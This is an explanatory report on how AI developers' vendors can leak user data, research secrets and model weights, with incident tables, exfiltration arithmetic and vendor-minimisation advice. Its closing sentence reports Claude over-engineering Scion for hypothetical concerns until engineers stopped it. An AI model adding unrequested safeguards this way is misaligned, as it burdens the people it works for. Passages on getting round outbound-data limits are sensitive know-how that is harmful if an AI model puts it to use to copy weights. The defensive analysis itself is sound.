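Vendors hold three kinds of user data, and each does different harm when it leaks. Identity data, such as names, email addresses and passport photographs, mostly helps thieves deceive people. The criminals who bought Coinbase's customer records still had to persuade each customer to hand over money, and most people who get a scam call like that probably hang up. But the harm lasts, because people rarely change their names or email addresses.

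Usage records cover what someone did, when and how much. They can do a lot of harm when tied to a name, as the Pornhub viewing records did, but little otherwise. For companies, billing data may be the sensitive part. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reports that the data stolen from Fireworks included customers' payment records, balances and credit use. Criminals who resell access to AI models could use such figures to pick accounts where a large charge would go unnoticed for a while. Greig cites Google's finding that fraudulent charges at some organisations had reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

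A thief can do harm with stolen conversations without deceiving anyone, because the text may already contain secrets. Those secrets may belong to people who have never used the product, such as a patient whose doctor asks a chatbot about a diagnosis. But without a name, the thief may not know whose secrets they are. Most of the Notion transcripts stolen from Fireworks did not name an author, while the OpenAI records stolen from Mixpanel included names but no conversations.

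An attacker who stole data from two vendors could link the records if both used the same user IDs. For example, an analytics vendor might store user ID 4471 beside the name Dana Ruiz, while a logging vendor stores prompts labelled only "4471". Neither vendor could tell from its own records that Ruiz wrote the prompts, but someone who broke into both could. Removing names from logs therefore protects users only as long as the attacker doesn't have the list that links IDs to names.

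Support platforms often hold all three kinds of user data directly, and a data warehouse may too. Cloud hosts and inference providers process the conversations. Login services hold little more than account details, but an attacker who controls one could log in as a user and read their whole history. A poisoned software package gives less direct access, since the attacker would usually still have to get from an engineer's computer to the production database.

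One person's conversations take up little space. Twenty exchanges a day of 500 words each come to about 60 kilobytes, or 22 megabytes a year, less than many phone videos. An attacker targeting one person can copy their conversations in seconds over an ordinary connection.

### Customer lists and espionage

Criminals generally want as many records as they can get, but a spy may want only a few and can use customer lists to help identify them.

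A foreign intelligence service that obtained an AI developer's sales records could look up which ministries and defence suppliers have accounts, and who administers them. If a company that makes parts for submarines went from three accounts to 60 in a month, the service would learn that a new project had probably begun and would have 60 names to investigate. It could then send a convincing message to one of the administrators, or look for a consultant who works for several of the customers. It could do all this without the text of any conversations. The AT&T records stolen in 2024 similarly showed who had called or texted whom, but not what they said.

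Some countries block foreign chatbots, and their governments may also want to find citizens who use them anyway. These users often connect through a service that hides their location, so the city recorded for an account might be wrong, but a list of account email addresses could still identify them.

Spies can get much of this information elsewhere. Employees mention the software they use on their professional profiles, companies issue press releases about AI contracts, and data brokers sell detailed records about individuals. A list of ordinary corporate customers is therefore probably less valuable to a government than to a rival's sales team. Vendor access could add more about organisations that keep their suppliers secret, and about how a customer's use changes from week to week, which few public sources record.

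### Research secrets that fit in a message

The most valuable research secrets can be tiny. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND. They report that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

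At that rate, *m* months of progress divide the computing bill by 2^(*m*/8). One year's progress divides it by about 2.8 and two years' by 8, so a company two years behind would pay $400 million for a result its rival could get for $50 million. No memo contains two years of progress, because the gains come from many small improvements and from engineers who know how to combine them. But a document containing even a tenth of the gain would be worth millions to a company about to start a large training run.

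A few pages of summary can also be more useful to a rival than gigabytes of raw logs, because the analysis is already done. Suppose a team tries 200 ideas at $500,000 each and finds that nine of them work. The raw logs might fill a large disk, and an outsider would need weeks to interpret them. A rival who read the team's summary would learn which nine ideas worked and avoid most of the $100 million search.

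Other secrets are just as short:

- Evaluation results tell a rival where a model is weak, and tell a government what it can do, such as finding software flaws, before the public knows.
- Release plans let a competitor bring forward its own launch or cut its prices first.
- A spreadsheet of staff pay may help a spy find an employee who feels underpaid.

Messaging, HR, code-hosting, experiment-tracking and labelling vendors hold much of this information directly. Other vendors can reach some of it indirectly if they have a token that can read mail or messages.

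Even file labels can be informative. 杨 lists the names, descriptions and creation times of customers' resources among the data that Fireworks' attackers reached. If a customer had given its models descriptive names, the attackers would have obtained a dated list of its projects.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways in which such insights could leak, many of which don't involve computers. The specialists in the study thought that attackers at every skill level could exploit human weaknesses, for example by getting an employee to say too much in casual conversation. Vendors still matter, because a researcher can reveal only what they know and remember, while a messaging service may store years of the whole company's messages in searchable form, and an attacker can copy them from another country.

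### The drafts that revealed Mythos

The existence of Claude Mythos became public 12 days before Anthropic announced the model, because Anthropic had left drafts in a publicly searchable data store. On March 26, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that the files also described an invitation-only retreat for chief executives. Pauwels, an outside reviewer, examined the material for Fortune (2026) and counted close to 3,000 files linked to Anthropic's blog that had not appeared on its public pages. Anthropic blocked public searches of the store after Fortune contacted it.

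Anthropic was probably using another company's content management system, the software in which staff prepare web pages. Anthropic told Fortune that a "human error" in the configuration of its system had exposed the drafts. The technology site Noqta calls the system "external" and says it made uploaded files public by default. "External" could mean that a vendor supplied the system, which is common, or that it served the public website. Neither outlet names a vendor.

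Nobody has reported a break-in either, so the leak belongs with mistakes in using a product rather than with attacks on vendors. But if Noqta is right that files were public by default, the product's design contributed, because staff had to hide each of thousands of files and any they forgot would be published.

Five days later, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally released the source code of Claude Code. That was also Anthropic's own mistake. Leaving a vendor would not have prevented it, and might not have prevented the mistake with the drafts, since a developer can misconfigure software it wrote itself.

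Anthropic described the exposed files as early drafts of content it was considering for publication, so most would have become public anyway. Anthropic lost control over the timing, and rivals and attackers had nearly two weeks' notice that a much stronger model was coming, but they didn't learn how to build one.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Unlike a memo, model weights are useful to a thief only if nearly all of a very large file is stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), an earlier study that considers only the weights, notes that frontier models take up terabytes. A thief who gets a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which the study puts at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would then need computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which it may be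 possible to work out from the weights.

The time needed to copy a model is

*t* = *N* × *b* / *r*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *b* the number of bytes used to store each one and *r* the transfer rate in bytes per second. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each is a terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. At 10 kilobytes per second, copying it takes 10⁸ seconds. The table compares this with the other two assets, taking 60 kilobytes for a memo of about 20 pages.

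| Transfer rate | Model of 1 trillion parameters | One user's conversations for a year (22 MB) | 20-page research memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kB/s | About 3 years | 37 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 22 seconds | Less than a second |
| 100 MB/s | 3 hours | Less than a second | Less than a second |

A developer can use this difference by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that copying the weights would take longer than detecting the theft. Okta's attacker, for example, had access for 19 days. To keep a terabyte from leaving in that time, total outgoing traffic would have to stay below about 600 kilobytes per second, and a careful developer would set the limit well below that. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind.

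Thieves have probably copied more than this from companies without such limits. The gang that claimed the Mercor theft said it had about four terabytes of data, and Mercor says the intruder had access for six days. If the gang told the truth, the intruder copied an average of nearly 8 megabytes per second. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about a day and a half.

Limits on outbound data are easier to set for a machine used for research than for one that serves customers. A service that generates a million tokens a second sends out roughly 4 megabytes of text per second, or about a terabyte in three days. A limit on the whole service can't be lower than its normal traffic, so the developer has to limit each machine separately and check that the outgoing data is text for customers.

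RAND also recommends removing programs' ability to copy the weights. Programs that run a model need to use its weights but seldom need to read the file freely. A copy-resistant interface accepts a prompt and returns an answer, and has no command for exporting the weights. An attacker who took over a program that uses the interface could query the model, but would also have to break the interface to steal the weights.

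### Where limits on outgoing data fail

The calculation assumes that the weights are in one place and leave through a network exit that the developer monitors, which is often untrue. Developers keep weights in cloud storage between runs, and an attacker with the right permissions might copy them to another account with the same cloud provider. The copy can stay on the provider's network, where it moves fast and never crosses the developer's exit. Backups have the same problem, and people check them less often.

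Storing model weights with more hosting partners gives attackers more places to steal them from. OpenAI's July 2026 vendor list includes six cloud infrastructure suppliers, though it doesn't show which of them hold weights. The security of each copy depends on the partner's own network, staff and limits, so an attacker will probably target the least careful partner.

An attacker with administrator credentials that can set the maximum rate can usually raise it, and can often grant storage permissions too. One attacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report gained that kind of control in about three hours. A limit protects the weights from such an attacker only if changing it requires a second person, or credentials that the attacker doesn't have.

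Engineers often store weights in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, which also shortens the time needed to copy them out. Using half a byte per parameter instead of one halves that time. A developer's smaller models are easier to steal than its largest. Adapters, which are files of extra weights that adjust an existing model to a particular job, are smaller still. An adapter with 100 million parameters at two bytes each is 200 megabytes and could be copied out in under six hours even at 10 kilobytes per second. It is useless without the model it adjusts, but a thief can download that model if it is open-weight.

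A rival can also copy much of what a model does without taking its weights, by training on its answers, though this distillation usually gives an imperfect copy. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse China-based AI companies of distilling American frontier models. Limits on outgoing data don't help, because the answers leave as ordinary replies. The rival may send its questions using API keys stolen from a vendor such as OpenCode.

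### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 methods of theft and rates how feasible each is for each kind of attacker. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, and sorts defences by the attackers they should be able to stop. Dan Lahav, one of the study's co-authors, leads Irregular, the firm whose test machines were online by mistake.

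| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest of those agencies |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on how companies protect their internal models, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. By that estimate, they should withstand a gang like ShinyHunters but not a determined government. The estimate is rough because the levels rest on the judgments of experts, who sometimes disagreed sharply, and because outsiders can't inspect a developer's defences.

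Anthropic has said that its ASL-3 security standard makes it highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, which may not include the most capable ones. Google DeepMind's framework recommends protection ranging from about SL2 to about SL4, with the higher levels for models that do AI research largely without people. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies and includes security for weights among the common elements. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are on the list, and Microsoft and Amazon also host other companies' models. Their policies concern frontier models that they develop themselves, so other developers can't assume that the policies cover their weights.

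SL5 is still mostly a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for it. The standard assumes an attacker with the resources of a state and techniques years ahead of what the public knows.

A security level applies to each copy of the model weights, including any held by a vendor, but RAND wrote its measures for AI companies. If a developer meets SL4 in its own data centre but stores a backup with a company that meets SL2, a professional thief who finds the backup does not need to attack the data centre.

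Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five similar levels for research insights. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal data classification, programmes to detect insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. The top two require measures such as shielded rooms and restrictions on researchers' travel, and may be impossible without a government's help. The main principle at every level above the first is compartmentalisation, giving each person and system only part of the information.

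Protecting research as well as weights requires stricter limits on daily work, because engineers constantly discuss methods but seldom handle the weight files. According to the study, a developer might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and the second for its research. The result of Cathedral's test looks much like such a choice, since Slack messages were within reach but, according to Anthropic, the weights were not. However, a less restrained attacker might have got further.

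### Has anyone lost weights through a vendor?

As of early December 2026, no public report describes a frontier developer losing the weights of a closed model through a vendor. The nearest case is the Fireworks breach, in which attackers reached some customers' "incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

Fireworks hasn't said whose models these were. Many of its customers adapt open-weight models, so the stolen files may have been customised versions of models that anyone can download. "Incomplete" is also ambiguous. Attackers who got only part of a file probably can't run the model, but a full copy of a model that was still in training can be run and may be nearly as good as the finished one. In the Chinese-language reports, 林 writes "incomplete" and 杨 writes "unfinished". Neither gives the file sizes,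 which would help to settle the question.

RAND knew of one earlier case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time permanently leaked, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Meta had sent its model to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to early customers. Because the weights leaked through people who had received them legitimately, both cases resemble a leak by a hosting partner more than a break-in, though the recipients were not vendors.

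The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened, partly because victims often don't know. The three inference providers that Dragos caught leaking prompts didn't know until Dragos told them. Gainsight couldn't determine where its tokens had leaked because it kept logs for only a year. Early statements can also be wrong without anyone lying. Fireworks' first bulletin, which 杨 dates to October 9, was wrong about whether anyone had reached customers' models, and the company took a month to correct it.

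Companies that know they have been breached may not disclose it. OpenAI did not tell the public about the 2023 intrusion into its messaging systems. Model weights contain no customer names or addresses, so their theft would not necessarily lead to the individual notices that made the Mixpanel and Mercor breaches public.

Much also depends on the thief. Extortion gangs publish samples to force a payment, and a stolen model offered for sale would attract attention. A government would have every reason to run the model in secret. Let *p* be the probability that a theft has happened, judged before considering the silence, and *d* the probability that a theft would have become public by now. After hearing nothing, the probability of a theft is

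*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10%, a figure chosen purely for illustration, and 90% of thefts by gangs come to light, the absence of reports lowers the probability of such a theft to about 1%. If only 10% of thefts by governments come to light, the probability falls only to about 9%. The absence of reports is therefore fairly reassuring about gangs but provides almost no reassurance about governments.

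The size of the weights is somewhat reassuring, because a terabyte leaving a closely monitored network should leave traces. But a developer may not know how closely its hosting partners monitor their networks.

### Incidents by asset reached

In the table, a step is one use of stolen access to enter another system. "None reported" means neither the companies nor outside investigators have described such a loss. The leak of Anthropic's drafts is included for comparison.

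| Incident | Steps beyond the vendor | User data | Internal research | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | 1 | Support cases and business contacts at many companies | None reported | None reported |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | 0 | Names, email addresses and locations of some OpenAI users | None reported | None reported |
| Mercor, March 2026 | 0 | None reported for the developers' users; experts' own documents taken | Possibly training methods | None reported |
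| Anthropic's drafts, March 2026 | No break-in | None reported | Plans for Mythos and an executive retreat | None reported |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 1 | None reported | Use of a restricted model | Use of the model, no copy |
| Context AI and Vercel, April 2026 | 3 | Customers' stored settings, some with passwords and keys | Some internal systems | None reported |
| TanStack and OpenAI, May 2026 | 2 | None reported | Access to some source code; credentials taken | None reported |
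| Fireworks, October 2026 | 0 | Customers' datasets and billing records, including Notion transcripts | Names and descriptions of customers' projects | Incomplete weights from some accounts |
| Fireworks to Cursor, October 2026 | 3 | Agent records, support emails | Archived source code | None reported |
| OpenCode, October 2026 | 1 | Possibly the API keys of 1.4% of Console users | None reported | Possibly model answers for distillation, no copy |
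| Cathedral's test of Anthropic, October 2026 | Unclear | Business contacts, basic account records | Pay, meeting transcripts, Slack messages | Not reached, according to Anthropic |

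## Using fewer vendors and giving each less access

Several vendors in these incidents had more data or access than their work required. Mixpanel could have counted clicks without email addresses, and Context AI's office program probably did not need every permission that a Vercel employee granted it. Vendor minimisation means using fewer vendors and giving each one less data and fewer permissions, for less time. A developer would start by listing every vendor and token and ranking them by how much they can access. It would then remove, replace, self-host or restrict each one, and practise cutting off the ones it keeps.

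### Finding every vendor and token

Payment records are the obvious place to start, but they miss free trials and anything an employee signs up for alone, as the Vercel employee did. Evans (2026), in *AI, tools and transformation*, writes that a typical big American company has hundreds and perhaps thousands of pieces of software, and very often doesn't know how many it has or which ones its staff use. The developer therefore has to combine several records:

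| Where to look | What it adds to the list |
|---|---|
| Payments and contracts | Vendors the developer pays |
| The company's login service | Programs that staff open with their work accounts |
| Approved applications in Google Workspace, Slack, Salesforce and GitHub | OAuth tokens, their permissions and who approved them |
| The code of the developer's own websites and apps | Tracking scripts and other outside code on users' devices |
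| Lockfiles and workflow files | Packages and actions |
| Logs of outgoing connections | Services to which the developer's machines send data |
| Vendors' own subprocessor lists | The vendors' vendors |

For each token, the list should give the service that issued it, the vendor that holds it, its permissions, its age, the date of its last use and the employee responsible for it. A company with such a list could have spotted a Gainsight token from 2017. Companies can usually revoke tokens that nobody has used for three months.

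Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends a similar inventory of everything a company exposes to the internet. It suggests giving an AI model read access to the code and traffic logs so it can list the parts that are no longer used. The same method should work for finding unused tokens. But a model that can read all those records has broad access of its own, and the finished list would help an attacker who obtained it find targets.

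### Ranking by reach

A developer can estimate what a breach of a vendor would expose by assuming that a thief takes everything the vendor holds, then working out what the thief could read immediately and which other systems the stolen credentials would open. The data may also contain credentials, as Cursor's agent records and Cloudflare's support cases did, so even a read-only key can lead to access to other systems. A developer can search its own data for credentials before a breach.

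How much effort a vendor deserves depends on both the chance that it is compromised and the harm that would follow. If each of *n* vendors independently has a probability *p* of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with the testing partners. If *p* is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, with 100 vendors and about 45% with 30. With the 19 companies on OpenAI's July 2026 list, it would be about 32%. To get below 10%, a developer could use at most five vendors, which is hardly possible for a company that needs computing power, email, payroll and a login service.

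Vendors aren't independent, though, because they share suppliers and software. Within ten days, the attacker who stole Drift's tokens copied data from companies across the technology industry, including Cloudflare, which is on OpenAI's list. A flaw in a common package can expose dozens of vendors in the same week.

Suppose the same 100 vendors each have a 1% chance of being compromised in an ordinary year. One year in ten, attackers get into a supplier that many of the vendors share, and each vendor's chance rises to 11%. The average is still 2%, but the chance of at least one compromise in a given year falls to about 67% because the incidents cluster. In a bad year, about 11 vendors are compromised. If compromises were independent at the same average rate, ten or more in one year would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

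The count also treats all vendors alike, so expected loss is a better guide. For each vendor, multiply the yearly chance of a compromise by the harm it would do, then add up the results:

*L* = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

This example uses invented figures. It assigns a lower chance of compromise to the five vendors with the broadest access because they probably spend more on security.

| Type of vendor | Number | Yearly chance, each | Harm, each | Expected yearly loss, all |
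|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tools with little data | 70 | 2% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Analytics, support and sales | 25 | 2% | $2 million | $1 million |
| Login, code hosting and cloud | 5 | 1% | $100 million | $5 million |

The total expected loss is $6.07 million. Removing all 70 small tools would cut the chance of at least one compromise from 86% to 43%, but it would reduce the expected loss by only about 1%. Narrowing permissions enough to halve the harm from a compromise at the five vendors with the most powerful access would reduce the expected loss by $2.5 million, or 41%, without changing the chance of a compromise.

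The sum is correct even if compromises aren't independent, because expected values still add. It is wrong when one vendor's data makes another's more harmful, as when an analytics vendor can link a name to the user ID in prompts held by a logging vendor. The developer can enter such a pair on its own line. The harm should include what users would suffer, since a developer that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm from exposing identity documents and private conversations.

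A small tool can also be put in the wrong row. Someone ranking Vercel's vendors would probably have put an office program that one employee was trying out among the 70. An average also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equal to a certain loss of $1 million, though few companies would. A developer can't undo the theft of its model weights, so it may reasonably refuse almost every vendor access to them, whatever the average loss comes to.

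### Remove, replace, self-host or restrict

Removing a vendor is the most thorough step, but it takes more than cancelling the subscription. The developer also has to revoke the vendor's tokens at the services that issued them, take its scripts and packages out of the code, close its staff's accounts and have it delete the data it holds. Trying an old token a month later is an easy way to check that it was revoked. Pornhub says it stopped using Mixpanel in 2021, but Mixpanel says an employee account at Pornhub's parent company last accessed the viewing records in 2023.

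Replacing two vendors with one may not reduce the expected loss. Suppose two vendors hold different data, and each has a 2% chance per year of a compromise that would cause $2 million of harm. The expected loss is $80,000 a year. If one of them takes over all the data, the chance is 2% and the harm is $4 million, so the expected loss is still $80,000. It falls to $40,000 only if the two vendors held copies of the same data, because the harm then stays at $2 million. Consolidation is therefore most useful where several vendors hold the same data, such as the customer list.

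The same applies to packages. According to Anthropic's guidance, most large codebases collect several libraries that do the same job, which gives attackers more opportunities for no benefit. An engineer can give a model the lockfile and ask which packages overlap, which Anthropic estimates takes an hour. If a small package is poorly maintained, Anthropic suggests having a model write the few functions the company uses.

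Self-hosting means running the vendor's software on the developer's own machines, which keeps the data in-house. Everything that remains gets restrictions.

### Rehearsing the cut-off

Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks on the day it heard of the breach, and Notion did so by the morning after its first warning. David advises companies to practise cutting such connections. Anthropic's guidance also recommends deciding beforehand who may take a service offline, replace a credential or block a network path, and how quickly they must be able to act. It suggests rehearsing five incidents in one week rather than the usual one, which would suit a developer whose vendors share suppliers.

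To rehearse cutting off a vendor, staff pick a quiet hour, revoke the vendor's tokens, block its network addresses and disable its employees' accounts. They record how long the last credential takes to stop working and what breaks. They may find that a nightly billing job depended on an unlisted key, or that the only administrator who could revoke the token was on holiday. Then they restore the connection and fix the problems they found.

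Some vendors, such as the login provider, are too important to switch off without a substitute. If the login service fails or an attacker takes it over, incident responders cannot log in through it, so they need a few emergency accounts that don't depend on it, with hardware keys kept in a safe.

Cutting off access quickly often won't prevent data theft, because copying the data can take only minutes, as it did at Cloudflare. It mainly protects systems the thief hasn't reached yet.

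### One analytics event, before and after

In the analytics example, the vendor's script reported a click on "Create API key" from Dana Ruiz's browser. To restrict the data the vendor receives, the developer removes the script and has the page send the click to the developer's own server. The server keeps only the fields on a short list, makes some of them less precise, replaces Dana's identity with a random ID and sends the result to the vendor.

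| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Clicked "Create API key" | The same |
| Time | March 3, 14:32:07 | March 3, 14:00 |
| Person | Name, work email address, user ID | Random ID, new each month |
| Organisation | Organisation ID | "Large business" |
| Page | Full address, sometimes with a project number | "API keys" |
| Referring site | Site she came from | Nothing |
| Location | Internet address, city | Country |
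| Device | Browser and operating system | "Desktop" |
| How long the vendor keeps it | Until the account closes, or longer | 90 days |

The product manager can still see that, for example, 3,400 of the 10,000 people who opened the key page went on to create a key. But nobody can look up Dana in the vendor's data to find out where she got stuck, so support staff have to use the developer's own records. Because the ID changes every month, the vendor also can't measure how many customers come back after a year, and the developer would have to calculate that itself.

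A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If an engineer adds a field for customers' phone numbers, a server with a permitted list discards it until somebody allows it, while a server with a forbidden list passes it on.

Some companies replace email addresses with their hashes, which gives much weaker protection than a random ID. The same address always produces the same hash, so an attacker with a list of a billion addresses can hash them all in minutes and look for matches. A random ID can't be computed from the address, and the table that links the two stays on the developer's server. If each vendor gets a different set of IDs, an attacker who breaches two vendors can't use the IDs to match their records.

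Rows without names can still identify customers. If the developer has only one large customer in Iceland, a row for a large Icelandic business identifies that customer, so the server should merge categories that contain only a few customers. Sending events through the developer's own server achieves little if the server forwards every field. The vendor would no longer run code in Dana's browser or see her internet address, but it would still have her name.

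If OpenAI had sent Mixpanel only the fields in the right-hand column, the thief of November 2025 would have had no names or email addresses to use for phishing. OpenAI would have lost some convenience, and its engineers would have had to maintain the filter. Users who block tracking scripts could no longer have blocked the tracking, because their browsers would have connected only to OpenAI, so a developer that does this should offer its own way to opt out.

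A short retention period limits how much data one theft can yield. If a developer sends a vendor ten million events a day, the vendor holds 7.3 billion after two years, but never more than 900 million if it deletes them after 90 days. The vendor has to delete its backups on the same schedule. Records of who used which token are an exception and should be kept longer than the one year for which Gainsight kept its logs. The developer can store these records itself.

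### Narrower credentials and a closed research network

A website chatbot that saves visitors' details in Salesforce needs to create one type of record, but it doesn't need to read support cases. Since an application generally has no more access than the user who approved it, the developer can create a separate Salesforce account with access to only that type of record and approve the chatbot from that account.

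Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. A token stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its life left, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. A thief with a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens unless each refresh token works only once, as Gainsight's now do. If the thief and the vendor both use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails, which is a sign that someone has a copy.

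Anthropic's guidance separates controls that hold against an attacker with unlimited patience from those that only make an attack tedious. It puts rate limits, extra steps between systems and login codes sent by text message in the second group, because AI models can keep working until they get through them. Hardware-bound credentials, expiring tokens and the absence of a network path are in the first group. A limit on outgoing data from weight storage is a kind of rate limit, but the weights are so large that copying them out under the limit can take months.

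Restricting a key to the vendor's network addresses stops a thief from copying the key and using it elsewhere, but it doesn't stop an intruder on the vendor's own machines. The restriction is weaker if the vendor runs on a cloud service whose addresses other customers share.

Decoy credentials can reveal a theft, though they don't prevent it. Dragos used them to catch inference providers leaking prompts, and a developer can do the same with all its vendors by planting a different fake key with each, for instance in an invented support ticket. If someone tries a key, the developer learns which vendor leaked it, perhaps before the vendor knows. A spy who wants only a customer list may never try a key, but including an invented customer with a real, otherwise unused email address might reveal the theft if someone writes to the people on the list.

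For internal research, a developer can build a network without any SaaS connections. The machines that train models and hold experiment records would have no route to the internet. Packages would come from an internal copy of the registry, with versions fixed and new releases held for a waiting period, and the experiment tracker would run inside the network. A token stolen from a sales tool would then give an attacker no way to reach those machines. The network would also need its own chat and document tools, because if researchers discuss their results on a vendor's messaging service, much of the valuable information leaves the network.

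### What developers have brought in-house

OpenAI has bought two of its vendors. In September 2025 it agreed to buy Statsig, a feature-flag company whose service its employees already used, for $1.1 billion in stock, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Buy Product Testing Startup Statsig for $1.1 Billion* (2025). An OpenAI job advertisement lists teams across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, advertising and other revenue, and model measurement among those that rely on Statsig.

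Three months later OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, the experiment tracker. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reported that OpenAI had used Neptune for more than a year and planned to keep it for itself. The reported price was under $400 million. OpenAI (2025) said it wanted more insight into how its models learn and did not mention security. But the purchase means that an independent company no longer holds records of OpenAI's training runs.

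Verdict (2025) reported that Statsig had more than 3,000 companies as customers, including Microsoft and Notion. A service with that many customers remains an attractive target whoever owns it. Neptune, by contrast, was to serve only OpenAI. Its founder, Niedźwiedź (2025), announced in *We are joining OpenAI* that it would wind down its outside services, and Neptune set March 5, 2026 as the date. Its other customers had about three months to export their records and find another tracker, so a developer's plans for cutting off a vendor also have to cover the vendor ending its service.

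In March 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was also building an in-house alternative to GitHub, the code-hosting service owned by Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI building GitHub alternative after frequent platform outages and disruptions* repeats The Information's explanation that GitHub outages had stopped engineers from working for up to several hours. GitHub acknowledged significant problems in February 2026.

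On November 2, OpenAI (2026) described the resulting code-storage system, Pando, which works with git, the standard program for tracking code changes. Pando first handled real traffic in April, according to 听雨 (2026), in *GitHub不堪重负！OpenAI收购替代品，A社原地自研，马斯克也要搞*. It now handles all development in OpenAI's main repository, and uploading a change typically takes nearly 80% less time than before, according to Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*. On November 4, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre, a code-storage company, to improve Codex.

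Anthropic replaced git for its main repository. Anthropic (2026) reports that its engineers merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, and that the existing tools could not handle the volume. Seven people built the replacement, Scion, along with tools for code review, code search and access control, and completed the move in five months. 听雨 notes that Anthropic's public repositories stay on GitHub.

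Scion keeps its data in Spanner, Google's database service, and in cloud file storage (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic's Scion*). Anthropic therefore still depends on a vendor for its code, but that vendor is a cloud company, a type of vendor it already has to trust with a great deal. Some people doubt that Anthropic had to build so much. Nesbitt cites an engineer at the data company Databricks who questions whether Anthropic needed the several hundred copies of its repository it ran before Scion. Databricks manages with fewer than ten, though its repository has a shorter history.

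Business software has changed less. In a series on its own use of AI, OpenAI describes a sales assistant it built called GTM Assistant and a contract reader called DocuGPT. The Information reported that DocuGPT is an internal tool that OpenAI doesn't plan to sell. But GTM Assistant works inside Slack, and Business Insider reported that in October 2025 OpenAI was still using Slack for messages, Salesforce for customer records, Workday for HR and Databricks for data. It also reported that OpenAI was willing to buy outside software where it was better.

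Such an assistant can even extend an attacker's reach. OpenAI says its salespeople used to prepare for calls by checking dozens of systems. If the assistant now does this for them, it presumably has access to many of those systems, and an attacker who took it over would need only one credential to reach them.

Anthropic once used Claude to build a workplace chat app similar to Slack as a test, according to The Information. Anthropic was still using Slack in October 2026, when Cathedral's agents reached its staff's messages there. Payroll and financial records may be even harder to move. According to The Information's *Why the SaaSpocalypse Isn’t Over For Workday*, AI is unlikely to completely replace the software that holds them.

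### The case against minimisation

**Self-hosted tools go unpatched.** A company that hosts its own tools has to notice and install each update itself. If a tool has six serious flaws a year and staff take ten days to patch each one, it is open to attack for 60 days, or 16% of the year. Patching each one within a day cuts this to under 2%. Gitea, a program for hosting code on one's own servers, fixed 21 flaws in one release in the autumn of 2026, according to Nesbitt. Many of them let a token meant only for public data reach private data or administrator functions.

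Anthropic's guidance recommends patching internet-facing programs within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and warns that AI is shortening the time attackers need to develop one. It advises organisations without a security team to let a provider run their database, login and email.

Frontier developers have security teams, so that advice isn't aimed at them. They can also keep internal tools off the internet. The Metabase attackers had to send a request to the server, which they could not have done if only staff on the company's network could reach it. The objection therefore applies mainly to email and customer-facing software, which must accept connections from strangers, and much less to dashboards and experiment trackers.

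The biggest cloud and login companies probably defend their systems better than an AI developer could defend a tool it ran itself, because they employ more security specialists than the developer can spare for any one tool. But those specialists protect the vendor's own systems, and many thieves get in through the customer's side. In 2024, attackers got into Snowflake customers' accounts with passwords stolen from the customers' staff. Large vendors also attract more skilled attackers. Their stronger defenses are a reason to keep the largest cloud and login vendors while watching their tokens closely. That reason is much weaker for a start-up with one product, a copy of the customer list and a handful of engineers.

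**Software built in-house has flaws too.** Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026 because someone bundled a debugging file into a routine update. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that it was the second such leak in just over a year. In-house software also has no outside users to report problems. AI can write and review it quickly, but the reviewing models miss some flaws. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of Scion to address hypothetical concerns.

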